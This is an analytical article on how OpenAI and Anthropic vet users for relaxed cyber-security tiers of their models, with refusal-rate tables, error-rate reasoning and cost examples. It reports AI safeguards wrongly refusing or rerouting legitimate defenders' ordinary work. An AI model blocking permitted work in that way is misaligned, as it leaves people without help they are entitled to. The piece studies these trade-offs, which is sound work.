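OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. It later added tiers for people who gave more evidence that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red is for authorised work that resembles an attacker's, such as writing exploits (programs that take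 advantage of a software flaw).

In August, OpenAI said that approved individuals could have either the Blue or the Red tier. By the end of November, individuals could apply only for Blue, and Red was for organisations, with a few exceptions, according to OpenAI's overview of the programme. An individual has to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. OpenAI also considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cyber security more broadly. That last factor relates to the harm done by a false reject, since refusing the maintainer of a widely used encryption library could leave many more people exposed than refusing an equally honest student.

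Blue reduces refusals on several models, including GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which require Red. Organisations need a separate approval on top of Red to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched in November for finding and confirming software flaws.

OpenAI tested how often its models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

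| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For a professional exploit developer, getting Blue instead of Red is almost the same as being refused, but a malware analyst may never need Red. These figures measure what each model will do for a user, not how often OpenAI approves the right people.

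An applicant refused by OpenAI can try again only if the verification page offers another attempt. Support staff can't override the decision or explain which check failed, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. People who already have access can ask Support to review a blocked request. If OpenAI suspends a customer's API access, the customer can appeal before the seven-day suspension ends (OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*).

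OpenAI does not appear to have published either error rate for its vetting. Its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. *Cybersecurity checks* says the automated monitoring may occasionally flag legitimate work and should affect "only a small portion of traffic".

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has three tiers. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December 2026.

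| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Break-in tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

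Individual applicants show a government photo ID, describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also attest that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices, and provide evidence of its testing work. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and it normally keeps users' data to check for misuse.

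Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. An organisation that applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits. Anthropic's software can still block approved users' work. In a September approval email that Fintable (2026) posted, Anthropic invites users to report suspected false positives, meaning blocks on legitimate work. Anthropic says it is trying to reduce these errors but doesn't appear to have published a rate for them or for its vetting decisions.

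Anthropic also releases the same class of model under two levels of safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described Fable 5 as a version of the Mythos class. The arrangement continues with Fable 5.1 for ordinary users and Mythos 5.1 for users who pass vetting. A researcher who fails the vetting can still use Fable 5.1 to review her code. If the two models are equally capable, she loses only the help that Fable's safeguards block.

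Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards. A virologist whose questions about a pathogen are blocked would need a separate exemption, and a security certificate or a record of published software flaws would not help reviewers decide whether to grant it.

### Defenders and researchers turned away

Many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates on several companies' models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some of the best-documented cases began in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. When software detected possible signs of a cyberattack, OpenAI rerouted the request to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity work.

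OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledged that the software could mistake legitimate work for an attack. Users rerouted from GPT-5.3-Codex to another model could regain access by joining Trusted Access, so a programmer with no interest in hacking might have had to verify his identity. At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool notified users of the rerouting. Others may have blamed GPT-5.3-Codex for the worse answers and never complained.

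A software bug seems to have made things worse. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter wrote that the bug had wrongly flagged users and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it, though this wasn't a statement from OpenAI. At the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) still referred to dozens of false positives that users had reported on Codex's public GitHub page. Repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sent. The reports don't show how many users were affected.

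Other people failed at the identity check or just after it. A researcher wrote in a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that Anthropic had approved them instantly but OpenAI had refused them, even though Persona had confirmed their identity. A colleague on the same team passed after trying several devices, which suggests a technical fault more than a judgement about intent. However, the researcher was applying for personal work and suspected that an earlier application for an organisation had caused the problem. An OpenAI representative replied that the process allowed neither retries nor appeals.

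Similar posts describe people who had already passed once:

- In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April opened a new account on Support's advice, because the old one couldn't meet the new security rules, and failed there.
- In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user lost access in July when a paid plan lapsed, and couldn't regain it after subscribing again.
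- In *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, a previously verified user was told they were no longer eligible, and others reported the same problem.

Nobody has independently confirmed these reports, and a malicious applicant could write the same post. However, OpenAI has admitted to an error in its verification process. It corrected the error, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised, and told their owners to reapply without any guarantee of approval. It does not say whether the error had let in people who should have failed. Either way, each honest member who lost access was a false reject.

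Some applicants are approved quickly. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and had an application approved about three hours later. The author thought the block had been correct, and suspected that published work tied to a specific organisation had helped the application. A three-hour delay does little harm unless the researcher is in the middle of stopping an attack.

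### Why nobody knows the error rates

A company can't check the intentions of a random sample of applicants as it could check users' birth dates. Intentions can also change after approval. Suppose a company correctly approves a penetration tester in March, his employer fires him in May, and he uses the model to attack his old firm in June. A trust gate therefore needs an error rate per month of access as well as one per application.

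Someone other than the vetted user may also be using the account. If a criminal takes it over, everything the company verified about its owner is still true. Two measures reduce this risk, though neither would have stopped the tester in June. OpenAI requires a physical key, which makes a takeover harder. Anthropic makes organisations replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.

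A larger gap in the data is how refused applicants would have behaved with access. If a company refuses 500 people and none of them attacks anybody, they may all have been honest, or some may have wanted to do harm but lacked the means. Lenders have the same problem, because they never learn whether someone they turned down would have repaid. Some lenders approve a random few of the applicants they would normally refuse and count the defaults. An AI company could try this with a lower tier and close monitoring, but it would be reckless where a single bad approval could cause a disaster.

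The record of approved users is incomplete too. Suppose a company approves 5,000 people and detects no misuse in a year. If its monitoring caught every case, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 5,000 approved users were malicious. If its monitoring catches only one malicious user in ten, that limit rises to about 30 in 5,000. The company can't tell which limit applies unless it knows its detection rate, and it can't calculate that rate from its own record because it doesn't know how many cases it missed.

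Companies can still partly measure how often vetting goes wrong. A second team could review a random sample of applications without seeing the first decision. If it would have approved 60 of 200 refused applicants, the company would know that its decisions are inconsistent, though not which team was right. Testers could apply with invented backgrounds, and the share approved would be a false accept rate for that kind of deception. Two companies could compare their decisions on applicants who consented to the comparison. If they applied the same standard to 1,000 people and disagreed about 80, they must have made at least 80 errors between them.

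Some refusals don't depend on whether the applicant is honest or malicious. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including a legal environment in which somebody could compel it to hand the access over, and customers who are mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. A firm that protects hospitals could be honest and still fail on the first. The firm would call that a false reject, while Anthropic would say it had judged the risk correctly. Similarly, OpenAI refuses a gifted 17-year-old under an age rule, without judging her intentions. If companies published refusals by reason, outsiders could at least distinguish mistakes from policy.

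### An example with 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tier with relaxed safeguards, and 10 of them are malicious. The vetting stops 9 of the 10 and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest applicants.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Approved | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |

Because so few applicants are malicious, about 98% of the people refused are honest. Whether the vetting is still worthwhile depends on the harm from approving one malicious applicant (M) and the harm from refusing one honest applicant (A).

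Compared with approving everyone, vetting keeps out 9 malicious applicants but also 500 honest ones, so it is worthwhile if M is more than about 56 times A. The company could instead decide not to offer the tier, which would keep out the one remaining malicious applicant but also the other 9,490 honest ones. That is better than vetting only if M is more than 9,490 times A. As the possible harm increases, the best choice therefore changes from approving everyone to vetting, and then to not offering the tier.

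M is hard to estimate because most of it may come from a very rare event. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $2,000, and a malicious user typically does $50,000 of damage but has a small chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The next table gives the total cost of each policy as a multiple of the cost of one wrongful refusal.

| Chance of a disaster per malicious user | M/A | Approve everybody | Vet | Offer the tier to nobody |
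|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 30 | 300 | 530 | 9,990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 75 | 750 | 575 | 9,990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 5,000 | 50,000 | 5,500 | 9,990 |
| 1 in 100 | about 50,000 | 500,000 | 50,500 | 9,990 |

Each of the three policies is best in at least one row. Nobody can say from experience whether the chance is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million, so two reasonable people could agree about every error rate and still disagree about which policy to use.

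M should include only the damage that the relaxed tier adds. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that security researchers complained Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can download open-weight models and use them with the safeguards removed. If those models were as good as the vetted ones, approving an attacker would add almost no harm, and refusing a defender would do little harm, because she could download them too. The gate matters to the extent that the vetted models are better than the open-weight ones.

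The harm from refusing a legitimate researcher may be larger than the researcher's own loss, since a flaw they would have found can hurt everyone who uses the software. CyberScoop reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities since April, when Anthropic gave it to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. That is roughly 200 per partner, but typical applicants are smaller than partners like Google and Microsoft, and other people might have found some of the same flaws.

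### Partial access, logging and revocation

The company in the example could also offer approved users a limited tier that provides 80% of the benefit but allows only 5% of the harm. The honest users who pass the vetting would each lose a fifth of A, about 1,900 in total, and the 500 refused would lose all of it. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100, the total loss is about 4,900, roughly half the loss from having no tier. At 1 in 1,000, it is about 2,650, less than half the loss from vetting for full access. At 1 in 100,000, the loss is more than four times that of full access with vetting, because the limited tier takes a fifth of the benefit from 9,490 honest users to guard against a very small risk.

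The 80% is an average, and OpenAI's test suggests that results can vary widely around it. On the most advanced requests, Blue provided almost none of what Red did. A limited tier therefore works best when the minority of users who need more can get it by passing a further check, an option both companies offer to organisations.

Logging and revocation reduce M by shortening the time an attacker has. If an attacker would spread his damage evenly over 60 days and the company cuts him off after six, it prevents 90% of the harm. Monitoring does little about a disaster that takes an afternoon. In the row with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of disaster, most of M is ordinary damage, so monitoring could cut M from $60,000 to $15,000. In the row with a 1 in 1,000 chance, nearly all of M comes from the disaster, and monitoring helps only if it catches the preparations.

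Monitoring can also lead to wrongful suspensions. If 1% of the 9,490 honest users were wrongly suspended each month, there would be about 1,100 wrongful suspensions in a year, more than twice the number of refusals at the start. Some suspensions could affect people who did nothing unusual, because OpenAI may suspend an entire organisation's API access if it doesn't label requests by user. One employee's odd request could then cut off 200 colleagues. With labels, OpenAI can suspend only that employee, after a human review and warnings.

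OpenAI's terms for trusted access also shift some of the cost to customers, who must cover third-party claims if somebody uses their approved credentials in breach of the agreement. This gives a bank or a large security firm a strong reason to guard its accounts. But it is unlikely to deter a criminal with a stolen identity, and a firm with five employees could not pay the claims from a disaster.

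### Comparisons with DNA orders and bank accounts

Companies that make synthetic DNA also have to decide which customers to trust. They can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and look into the customer before shipping. Most orders match nothing dangerous, so the companies can save their most careful checks for the few that do. Anthropic takes a similar approach when it tells programmers that they don't need verification to review code or fix known flaws, and should apply only if the safeguards block their work.

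The comparison is weaker for the request itself. A sequence from a dangerous virus is the same whoever orders it, and a tester can measure how often the screening recognises it by submitting orders with known contents. Recognising the virus doesn't show whether the customer is a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist, so the customer check is missing the same data as a trust gate. A DNA company can also hold a parcel for a week while someone telephones the laboratory, whereas a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds and may send thousands of requests a day. People can't review each one, so AI companies vet the user once and leave the rest to software.

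For biology models the comparison is closer, since a vetting team could ask for some of the same evidence, such as a laboratory's safety approval and the name of its biosafety officer. M may be higher than in cyber security because people can't be protected from a newly discovered pathogen within days, as software can be patched. But an attacker who gets instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and skill, and a DNA company has another chance to stop him.

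In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares AI vetting with the "know your customer" rules in finance. Banks verify a new customer's identity and then monitor the account, because proof of identity doesn't show how the customer will use the account later. AI companies have copied this combination more closely than any other part of banking.

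Banks get better feedback on their vetting mistakes than AI providers do. A fraud victim notices that money is missing and can usually name the account it went to, and the bank holding that account can then check what it knew about the account holder. A company whose network has been hacked may never find out whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one, so the AI provider may not learn that it approved an attacker.

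Some banks also create false rejects by refusing whole groups of customers when checking them costs more than they bring in. Charities that work in war zones have lost accounts this way. An AI company has a similar incentive to refuse independent researchers, because each may pay for only one subscription, while a bad approval could end up in the news. Bank customers in many countries can at least complain to a regulator or an ombudsman. People refused by OpenAI can write to Support, but Support can't explain or change the decision.

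### Large institutions and independent researchers

Axios argued in June that AI companies were becoming "kingmakers" in cyber security because access to the strongest models had become a competitive advantage. The first partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google and JPMorganChase. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries. By October, it planned to move existing Glasswing members into its highest tier without a new approval for current models, while new applicants for that tier faced an in-depth review.

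The evidence that Anthropic accepts for Red Team Access also suits large organisations. An in-house team can submit the cyber security part of its annual report, a recognised security certificate, or proof that for at least 12 months it has paid outsiders to report flaws. Smaller testing firms have a separate route, which requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and a recent piece of work or a reference. A self-employed researcher can't use this route, however good her record, and can apply only for the lowest tier at either company.

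Providers have good reasons to prefer organisations to individuals. An organisation can check its employees' backgrounds, control their devices, and confirm that the owner of a system authorised the test. If an individual says that a client asked her to break into a server, the provider may have only her word for it. With M at thousands of times A, it makes sense to demand evidence that many honest people can't provide.

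An organisation's size is a poor substitute for that evidence, though. An organisation with 75 approved users has 75 accounts that somebody could steal or misuse. If each account had a 1% chance of this in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one incident would be 53%. This risk is a reason to cap approved users, as Anthropic does, and not to assume that a famous company is a safe customer.

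A low overall refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. In the example, the vetting refused 5% of honest applicants, or about 500 people, so the company could truthfully report that it approves 95% of them. Suppose 9,000 of the honest applicants worked for established organisations and 990 worked alone. If the vetting refused 2% of the first group, or 180 people, the other 320 refusals would be about a third of those who worked alone.

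OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered money to smaller defenders. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others, according to its Daybreak page. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. This helps a community bank that can't afford a tier it qualifies for, but it doesn't help a bug hunter who can't get approved.

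If M is large, the company would do better to let people who work alone borrow the controls they lack than to lower the standard for all of them. A university or software foundation could sponsor a researcher, confirm which systems she may test, and lend her a managed device. The company could then give her the higher tier for one project and withdraw it when the project ends. This would carry much less risk than permanent approval, and reviewers could compare the logs with a specific task.
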